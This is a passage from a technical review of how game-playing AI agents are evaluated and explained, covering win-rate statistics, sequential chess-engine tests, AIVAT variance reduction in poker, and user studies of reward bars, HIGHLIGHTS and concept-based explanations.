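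With 4,101 games, the model was only as accurate as it would have been with 56% as many plays (about 2,291 games' worth), each from a separate game. This share fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. Using every play was still much better than keeping one from each game, because the additional plays helped the model learn how the chance of winning varies between states.

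The usual error margins were also too narrow. To calculate them, analysts often refit a model many times on random resamples of the data and measure how much its estimates vary. When Brill and colleagues resampled individual plays, intervals that should have contained the true chance of winning 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games, and then plays within them, raised this to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to make the resamples much smaller than the original data, which widened the intervals to an average of 6.3 percentage points.

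They could find the right width only because they knew the true probabilities. They expect the problem to be worse in real football, which is far more complicated than their game. Analysts should therefore be cautious about crediting a single play with adding one or two points, although the errors in the estimates before and after the play may partly cancel.

Brill and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, then using them to simulate games. Each play then provides its own observation, but any simplification in the simulator affects the results. A designer who has the game program and the agent can avoid this by simulating with the real rules.

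### How many games a test takes

Simulated games avoid confounding if the analyst decides which action the agent takes. They still leave sampling error. If an agent's true win rate is p, the standard error of its observed win rate over n independent games is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For an agent that wins half its games, this is 5 percentage points after 100 games, 1.6 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 10,000.

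Suppose we want to compare an agent with a version that makes one kind of decision differently, and each version plays its own games against the same opponents. If their true win rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of games each version needs is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 95% confidence and 80% power. The test has a 5% chance of finding a difference if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the assumed difference if it is real. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 games per version. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000, because a difference one third as large needs about nine times as many games.

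Starting simulations from the position in question can save most of this work. In the running example, guarding raises the win rate in that position from 55% to 70%, and detecting this difference takes only about 160 continuations for each action. The position arises in one game in five, so always guarding would raise the win rate over all games by only 3 points. An analyst who compared whole games would need about 8,700 in total to detect that, if the agent won about half. Multiplying the difference measured from the position by the position's frequency gives the effect on the overall win rate.

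This shortcut suits a decision that arises at most once per game. If the new decision changes how often the position comes back or affects thousands of positions, the analyst has to let the new version play whole games.

### Sequential tests of chess engines

Chess engine developers face this problem whenever they change their programs. Most changes to a strong engine have tiny effects, which developers measure in Elo points, the units of the chess rating system. In a game without draws, a gain of 2 Elo points raises a player's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 50.3%. Even if the new version played the old one directly, a test of fixed length would need about 240,000 games to detect this gain with the same confidence and power.

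A sequential test checks the evidence as the games come in and stops when it is strong enough. The developers first choose two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth 0 points and that it is worth 2. After each batch of games, they calculate:

L = log [P(results so far | the change is worth 2) / P(results so far | the change is worth 0)]

If developers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, a change passes when the log-likelihood ratio L rises above about 2.94 and fails when L drops below about −2.94. Tests of clear improvements and clear failures finish quickly, but a test can take much longer when the true Elo gain lies between the two hypothesized values. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives these values as 0 and 2 Elo for Stockfish's shorter test games, and 0 and 10 Elo for weaker engines, whose developers can still find larger gains.

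The developers have to choose the stopping rule in advance. If they ran an ordinary test, checked it after every batch and stopped as soon as it reached 95% confidence, they would accept useless changes far more than 5% of the time. Stopping at a favourable moment also tends to exaggerate the gain, so the raw score of a successful test isn't a good estimate of how much the change contributed.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes another way to reduce the number of games needed. The test platform scores games in pairs, in which each version plays both colours from the same opening. A pair has five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins. If an opening favours White, the advantage largely cancels within the pair, so the result more closely reflects the difference between the versions.

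Developers can use the same kind of test to check whether an existing feature still contributes to winning. They remove the feature and test whether the engine has become weaker by more than they will accept. The Chessprogramming wiki describes such a test for a feature called Counter Moves. Developers could measure the contribution of one kind of decision in the same way, by replacing it with a default action and testing the altered agent.

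### Subtracting luck from poker results

Even a few thousand games may be too many when people have to play them. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2016) that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Their method, AIVAT, makes each hand more informative by subtracting estimated luck from its result. The die roll from the earlier version of the running example shows the principle. Capture wins 55% of the time overall, 80% after a good roll and 30% after a bad one. We can correct each result for the roll:

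corrected result = result + (chance of winning before the roll − chance after the roll)

After a good roll, a win counts as 0.75 and a loss as −0.25. After a bad roll, a win counts as 1.25 and a loss as 0.25. The average is still 0.55, but the variance falls from 0.2475 to 0.185, so we need about a quarter fewer games for the same precision.

We calculate the chance before each roll by averaging the estimated chances after it, weighted by the die's true probabilities. The corrections then average to zero even if the estimates are wrong, so they don't bias the average score, though better estimates remove more noise. Burch and colleagues point out that a player therefore can't get a better average score by adapting to the evaluation method.

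Earlier methods corrected for the cards in this way. AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own random choices. Good poker players have to vary their actions at random, and the correction is possible because the researchers know the probabilities the agent used. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held. The opponent can't see the agent's cards and would have acted the same way whichever of them the agent held, so a single hand gives information about many possible hands.

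Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, with a weak poker program playing against itself:

| Method | Standard deviation of the result, in chips |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 |
| Correcting for the cards | 21.29 |
| Also averaging over possible private cards and some final actions | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by about 68%. The number of hands a test needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands would give the same precision. The reduction was almost the same when the program played a much stronger opponent. In a tiny poker game with nearly perfect value estimates, AIVAT removed more than 99% of the standard deviation. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random and the estimates no longer matched the play.

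Researchers have since used AIVAT for matches between people and the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT reduced noise even more for DeepStack than in the original experiments.

AIVAT needs the exact probabilities of the chance events and the policy of at least one player. People can't state their own policies as exact probabilities, so a human opponent's random choices stay in the result as noise. AIVAT also gives only the average result of a whole policy, so to measure one kind of decision, we would have to apply it to games played with and without that decision and compare the averages.

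### Dependence on the opponents

A win rate applies only to the opponents in the test, however precise it is. Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and we want to know whether it should switch to paper. If half its opponents play scissors and a quarter play each of the other moves, rock wins 50% of games and paper wins 25%, so switching lowers the win rate by 25 points. If half play rock and a quarter play each of the other moves, switching raises it by 25 points.

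In non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, testing each new version of an agent only against the previous one can lead back to an earlier version. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so a designer could accept three changes in a row, each with a perfect score, and end up with the original agent.

In *SPRT when not used for self testing*, a discussion among chess programmers, one participant says that results against a single opponent don't interest them. Andrew Grant replies that testing against a group of engines requires an up-to-date measurement of the strength of the old version of the engine being tested. Suppose a change passes a test for a gain of at least 5 points but is really worth 30. If the developer assumes a gain of only 5, the next change could make the engine worse and still pass. Playing the new version against the old one avoids this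 error, but it doesn't measure how either would do against other engines.

Card games have the same problem on a larger scale. As *Using a Pseudo-Propensity Score Matching to reduce sample bias* explains, a deck's overall win rate is a weighted average of its win rates against other decks:

overall win rate = sum over opposing decks of (share of games against that deck) × (win rate against it)

The shares change over time. *Probability in MTG* (2020) points out that if players learn that one deck wins more often, more of them will switch to it, which changes the win rates of all the decks.

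A move's contribution can also change sign from one opponent to another. In the running example, capturing lowers the chance of winning by 15 points against the fixed opponent. Suppose it raises the chance by 5 points against a timid opponent who seldom strikes back. If the position is equally common against both, capturing is the better choice on average only if more than three quarters of the opponents are timid. Separate results for each type of opponent let readers calculate the average for any mixture, which they can't do from the combined figure.

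### When wins are too rare to count

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and language-model agents improve as they repeat a game. Thirty-two students played 709 games of a small version of Othello, Four in a Row, or CircleCat, in which the player builds walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Four agents designed to learn from their own experience played the same games.

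The researchers concluded that wins and losses alone were too weak and insensitive a signal of learning. Between the first and last ten games, the students' median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. None of the agents won any of the last ten games in the comparison.

They therefore scored every move against a greedy baseline, the move that looks best at first sight. In Othello, this is the move that flips the most discs immediately, and in CircleCat it is the wall closest to the cat. A solver or another scoring program rates all the legal moves, and a formula converts the ratings into shares P that add up to 1. The main score is then:

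greedy value difference = average of [P(the player's move) − P(the greedy move)]

A second score covers only traps, which are positions where the greedy move is much worse than the best one. It measures how often the player chooses a better move than the greedy one.

The students' median scores improved within the first two groups of five games. In positions where one move was much better than the others, 11 of 12 players improved in Four in a Row and 10 of 11 in Othello. The agents' gains were irregular and often disappeared, even when the agents had written themselves sensible advice.

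Scoring each move provides many observations per game and can show progress even when the player keeps losing. But the small number of games accounts for part of the difference. With ten games and a true win rate of 10%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, so only a very large improvement would have been visible. More games or weaker opponents would have made the win rate more informative.

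The shares P are also not win probabilities. In Othello, for example, the ratings come from a search that looks five moves ahead and scores positions for mobility and good squares, so they share some of the weaknesses of shaped rewards. A player can avoid a trap without playing well. If the greedy move is the worst of seven legal moves, the other six count as successes, though some may still lose the game.

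## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An agent rewarded only for winning has no rewards for captures or income that could explain its moves. Its action values are estimated chances of winning, and an estimate of 70% for one move and 55% for another doesn't show people what the agent expects to happen in the game.

### Explaining a chance of winning by predicted events

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, deal with this problem by building the agent in two parts. The first part predicts events that people can understand, such as damage to a base. The second calculates the action value from those predictions and nothing else:

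Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

Fᵢ(s, a) is the total amount of event i that the agent predicts if it takes action a and then follows its policy. C is a neural network that learns to combine these predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the events are reward components and C adds the predictions together.

If C were a weighted sum, each prediction's share of the difference between two actions would be its weight times the difference in the prediction. A neural network has no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients. They move in a straight line from the predictions for action b to those for action a, and average how steeply C rises with each prediction on the way:

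θᵢ = average of ∂C/∂Fᵢ along the line from F(s, b) to F(s, a)

These averages serve as the weights, and the shares add up to the full difference:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = sum over i of θᵢ × [Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b)]

For example, suppose C multiplies the share of its own base the agent expects to keep by the share of the enemy base it expects to destroy. Action a has predictions of 0.9 and 0.8, and action b has 0.5 and 1.0, so their values are 0.72 and 0.50. The slope for the first prediction is the second prediction, which averages 0.9 along the line, so the first contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = +0.36. The slope for the second is the first prediction, which averages 0.7, so the second contributes 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14. The two contributions add up to 0.22, the difference between the values of the two actions.

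Lin and colleagues tested the method on Tug of War, a game they made using StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in each. Before each wave of fighting, the players choose a lane and buy buildings that produce soldiers for it. Of the three types of soldier, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

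The agent's only reward is 1 for a win. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and at most 40 decisions in a game, discounting lowers the value of a certain win by no more than 0.4%, so the action values are close to estimates of the chance of winning. The agent predicts 17 quantities, of which twelve are the damage to each of the four bases from each type of soldier and five describe how the game ends. A bar for damage therefore shows how much the expected damage changes the estimated chance of winning, although the agent earns no reward for damage.

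In one position, enemy Immortals threatened the agent's top base, and the agent bought four Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the top lane. Lin and colleagues compared this with spending as much as possible on the bottom lane. The agent predicted that the Immortals would do almost no damage to the top base after its own choice and 80% damage after the alternative. This difference in predicted damage contributed most to the difference in value between the two choices, as a player who knew the game would expect.

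The second example comes from a game that the agent lost to an opponent it hadn't met in training. A large enemy force was attacking the bottom lane, and the agent had enough money to defend its base but bought only a single Baneling building. The bars show that the agent preferred this to a stronger defence mainly because of the damage it expected its Banelings to do later in the top lane. One bar counted in favour of defending the bottom base, but it was too small to change the decision, and the enemy destroyed the base.

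Lin and colleagues think the agent made this mistake because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. The bars correctly showed why the agent preferred its move, but they added up to a gain in the agent's estimate of its chance of winning, and that estimate was wrong against this opponent.

The 17-feature agent won nearly all its games against its training opponent, so limiting it to understandable predictions didn't stop it from learning to play well. With 131 predictions, the explanations became much harder to read, and some forecasts were impossible, such as a negative number of surviving soldiers. Lin and colleagues were the only judges of the explanations and left tests with other people to future work.

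### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects at each decision. The agent gains points for harming enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed. It tries to maximise its score, and the game has no winner.

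Each participant belonged to one of four groups. The first group saw only the game and the score. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game state that most affect the agent's estimates. The third instead saw reward bars for six kinds of reward, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers graded.

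People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Across all groups, participants with reward bars scored significantly higher than those without them (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never seemed to attack an ally if it had any other choice. Eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. The predictions came from training the agent with a form of SARSA, whose estimates include the random moves an agent makes while it is learning. The bars therefore showed the agent's estimates accurately but didn't predict its behavior well.

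The results for predictions were much less clear. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, no group was consistently best, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At one decision, every participant who had only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was important there, and the researchers think people needed the saliency maps to see this. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both complained that there was too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

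Knowing what an agent values is thus not enough to predict its next move. But researchers' scoring methods may also hide some of what people have learned. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that marking each prediction as right or wrong works badly when there are many possible moves. One of their two analyses uses a board game with 36 squares, where a random guess at the first move would be right less than 3% of the time.

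Koujalgi and colleagues give people partial credit for a wrong prediction, based on how the agent values and ranks the moves. Someone who predicts the agent's second choice scores better than someone who predicts its last. If the agent plays for points, this credit also depends on points. In a game that rewards only winning, the same method would measure how much lower the agent's estimated chance of winning is with the predicted move than with the move it chose.

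### Identifying what an agent prioritises

Septon and colleagues asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritises, a question better suited to reward bars. They analysed answers from 127 people about highway-driving agents and from 159 people about Pac-Man agents. The agents differed in how much weight their training gave each reward.

Some participants saw reward bars and others didn't. Within each group, some saw states selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the rest saw states drawn at random from the agent's play. HIGHLIGHTS normally selects states with a large gap between the highest and lowest action values. In Pac-Man, the researchers instead used the gap between the two highest values, because several of the nine joystick moves do the same thing and an agent may never learn accurate values for moves it ignores. They also used a version of the algorithm that leaves out states too similar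 to those already selected.

In a game that rewards only winning, the gap between the two highest values would estimate how much the best move raises the chance of winning over the next-best move. HIGHLIGHTS would then select the decisions that mattered most for the result.

Reward bars improved people's answers in both games, with stronger evidence in Pac-Man (p < 0.001) than in the driving game (p between 0.01 and 0.02). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man but made no significant difference in the driving game. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant overall benefit, though it may have helped with close comparisons. When asked about a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both explanations answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos alone and 18% for random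 videos alone.

These results are good evidence that reward bars help people identify priorities, but the task favoured the bars. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars also display. Septon and colleagues themselves suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

The study also used HRA to train the agents, and HRA's component values each assume a different future. Its bars can show which reward an agent favours even if they don't accurately predict the rewards it will collect. The participants didn't have to predict those rewards, so the study doesn't show whether the bars would have misled them.

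People who saw the bars answered more accurately than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned.

### Judging which agent plays better

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) asked 133 people to compare the performance of three Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the ordinary game score, one only on eating power pills, and one on the ordinary score with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short videos of the agents with the score hidden. For each of the three pairs, they chose which agent should play on their behalf, and they earned a bonus for each correct choice.

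The videos showed either scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly selected ones, with or without saliency maps:

| What people saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random scenes | 54% |
| Random scenes with saliency maps | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with saliency maps | 71% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Without saliency maps, participants made significantly better choices after seeing HIGHLIGHTS scenes than after seeing random scenes (p = 0.014). The apparent benefit of adding saliency maps to random scenes was less certain (p = 0.062), and adding them to HIGHLIGHTS scenes made almost no difference.

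Participants also described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it. HIGHLIGHTS clearly helped them pick the right objects, while saliency maps didn't. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agents relied mainly on what was close to Pac-Man, but they were hard to interpret. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered many parts of the screen, when it hadn't learned which parts were important.

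Of all these tasks, choosing the better agent comes closest to testing whether people understand winning. But in this study, the better agent was the one with the higher average score over 10,000 recorded steps of Pac-Man, which has no opponent. The same task would test understanding of winning if the agents played a two-player game and the correct answer was the agent with the higher win rate.

HIGHLIGHTS selects scenes by the agent's own action values. If the agent's rewards conflict with winning, the selection could leave out the decisions that lose it games.

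The choice of scenes affects tests of other explanations too. Anyone who tests explanations of single decisions has to choose which decisions to show, as Huber, Weitz and colleagues note in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a short version of the same paper. Anderson and colleagues, for example, picked their 14 decisions for a mix of variety and similarity. Some of what people learn in such a study may come from the choice of examples rather than from the bars or maps.

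### Changing people's minds about a move

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and decide whom to help and whom to attack. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) develops explanations for a version in which players can communicate only through their moves.

Their main explanation estimates how good an action is for every player. The program simulates the next turn many times with that action, while the other players follow their usual policies, and averages the results:

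expected utility for player j = average of [reward to j on this turn + γ × estimated value of the next state for j]

A second explanation measures how closely two players' interests agree. The program simulates turns without fixing anyone's action and calculates the correlation between the players' utilities. A strong positive correlation suggests that the two can benefit together, while a strong negative correlation suggests that they are rivals. A third explanation shows the moves the other players will probably make.

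The researchers recruited 26 people who knew the game and analysed the answers of 23. Each person saw three positions and a different explanation for each: the other players' likely moves, the utilities with the correlations, or all of these together. In every position, participants rated how willing they were to choose each of two strategies, one with a higher expected utility than the other, before and after seeing the explanation.

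| Explanation | Became more willing to choose the better strategy | Became less willing to choose it | Became less willing to choose the worse strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players' likely moves | 57% | 17% | 52% |
| Utilities and correlations | 65% | 9% | 43% |
| All together | 65% | 0% | 57% |

These changes were statistically significant for all three explanations. When participants saw everything together, 41% also gave a higher rating to their understanding of how the strategy would affect friends and enemies. After seeing only the likely moves, 23% did, and that change wasn't significant.

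The study measured whether explanations change people's preferences. Participants weren't asked to predict an agent's moves, identify its priorities or judge which agent plays better. The "better" strategy was the one the program estimated to be better, and the utilities in the explanation came from the same kind of estimate. If those estimates were wrong, an explanation could persuade people to choose a strategy that lowers their chance of winning, and this would still count as a success in the experiment. Playing the positions out many times with each strategy would provide an independent check.

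The researchers found a similar effect in a second study, with 33 computer science students and a game in which three suspects exchange messages and then accuse or clear one another. After seeing the explanation, the students shifted their opinions about which of two messages to send towards the one with the higher expected utility in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%.

### Reasons in words

Words can be easier to understand than bars, but a sentence can more easily mix a true description of a move with an untested claim about why it was good. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) studies explanations that use concepts from the game. In Connect 4, for example, the system recommends a column because the move controls the centre and creates a three-in-a-row. Other concepts include blocking an opponent's win and completing four in a row.

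The researchers wrote rules that recognise each concept on the board, and trained a model to match moves with the right explanations. They also used the concepts to decide when to give an agent shaped rewards during training. This agent used about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach about the same win rate as one without shaped rewards.

Seventy-five people then took part in a test, divided into five groups. Everyone played three scored games, watched an expert agent play, and played three more. While watching, one group got no information about the agent's moves. The second saw which move the agent would make, and the third also saw how that move's value compared with those of the other moves. The fourth and fifth groups saw concept-based explanations, chosen by the exact rules for one group and by the trained model for the other.

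The people who saw the model's explanations improved significantly more than those in the first three groups, and about as much as those whose explanations came from the exact rules. But the model sometimes picks the wrong explanation. While the agent was training, for example, the model was wrong about 14% of the time. People's improvement therefore doesn't show that every explanation they saw was true.

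Das and colleagues measured improvement by each player's average shaped reward per move, and these rewards were for the same concepts that the explanations taught. Someone who learned to make more three-in-a-rows could therefore score higher without winning more games. Counting wins against a fixed opponent before and after the explanations would have tested whether players won more, but with about 15 people per group and three games each, only a large change would have been detectable.

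Concepts can also overwhelm people, as researchers found in a test with 105 participants. In the game they used, Lunar Lander, nearly every action slows the lander down or reduces its tilt, so the full explanations kept repeating the same long list of reasons. People's scores improved significantly only when the system both left out the less urgent reasons and grouped repeated actions into one sentence.

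Language models can write reasons without a fixed list of concepts. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a rationale for each sequence of actions in records of professional StarCraft II matches. They then trained three smaller language models, each for a different style of play, on the actions and rationales. During a game, the three models propose plans with reasons, and another language model combines the plans into one.

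Ahn and colleagues report that including rationales improved the agents' decisions. They also compared three ways of combining the plans in games against the built-in opponent at level 7 of 10. The system won most often when the planner considered the rationales and the strategic goals behind the proposals. In the full test at this level, it won 82% of 50 games as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, against the Zerg. As the Terrans, it won only 10% of its games against the Protoss and none against the other two factions. The researchers attribute this to the Terrans' need for precise control of individual units, which the system doesn't focus on.

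Higher win rates show that the rationales were useful for training, but the rationales may still have been false. GPT-4o-mini wrote them after the matches, using only the match records, so it could not know what the professionals had been thinking. A rationale could help an agent learn which actions belong together even if the players chose those actions for a different reason. It could also describe a real benefit of a plan that would have won just as often without that benefit.

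Each claim in a written reason needs a separate test. Suppose the agent in the running example says, "I captured a piece because that gives me the best chance of winning." The game record confirms the capture, but simulated games show that the claim about winning is false, since Capture wins 55% of the time and Guard wins 70%. In a game like chess, a strong engine's evaluation could provide a similar check. But neither simulations nor an engine can show whether the agent captured for the reason it gave. That requires looking at how the agent chose its move, and its component values show that the reward for the capture decided the choice.

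### Reward bars compared with win contributions

None of these user studies showed one group reward bars and another group win contributions for the same moves. Anderson et al. and Septon et al. compared reward bars with saliency maps, videos or no explanation, in games where the agents played for points. In the Connect 4 study, one group saw the values of moves, but nobody saw reward bars.

A study could compare the two kinds of explanation directly, using the running example as one item. One group would see the three reward bars for choosing Capture over Guard, and the other would see each move's chance of winning. Both groups would then say why the agent captured and which move gives it the better chance of winning.

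The second group's explanation answers the second question but doesn't explain the agent's choice. The first group's explanation has enough information to answer both questions, since the bar for winning is negative. But people might look only at the total of +1.75 and conclude that capturing was also the better way to win. If so, the researchers could test whether adding the two win probabilities to the chart corrects the mistake.
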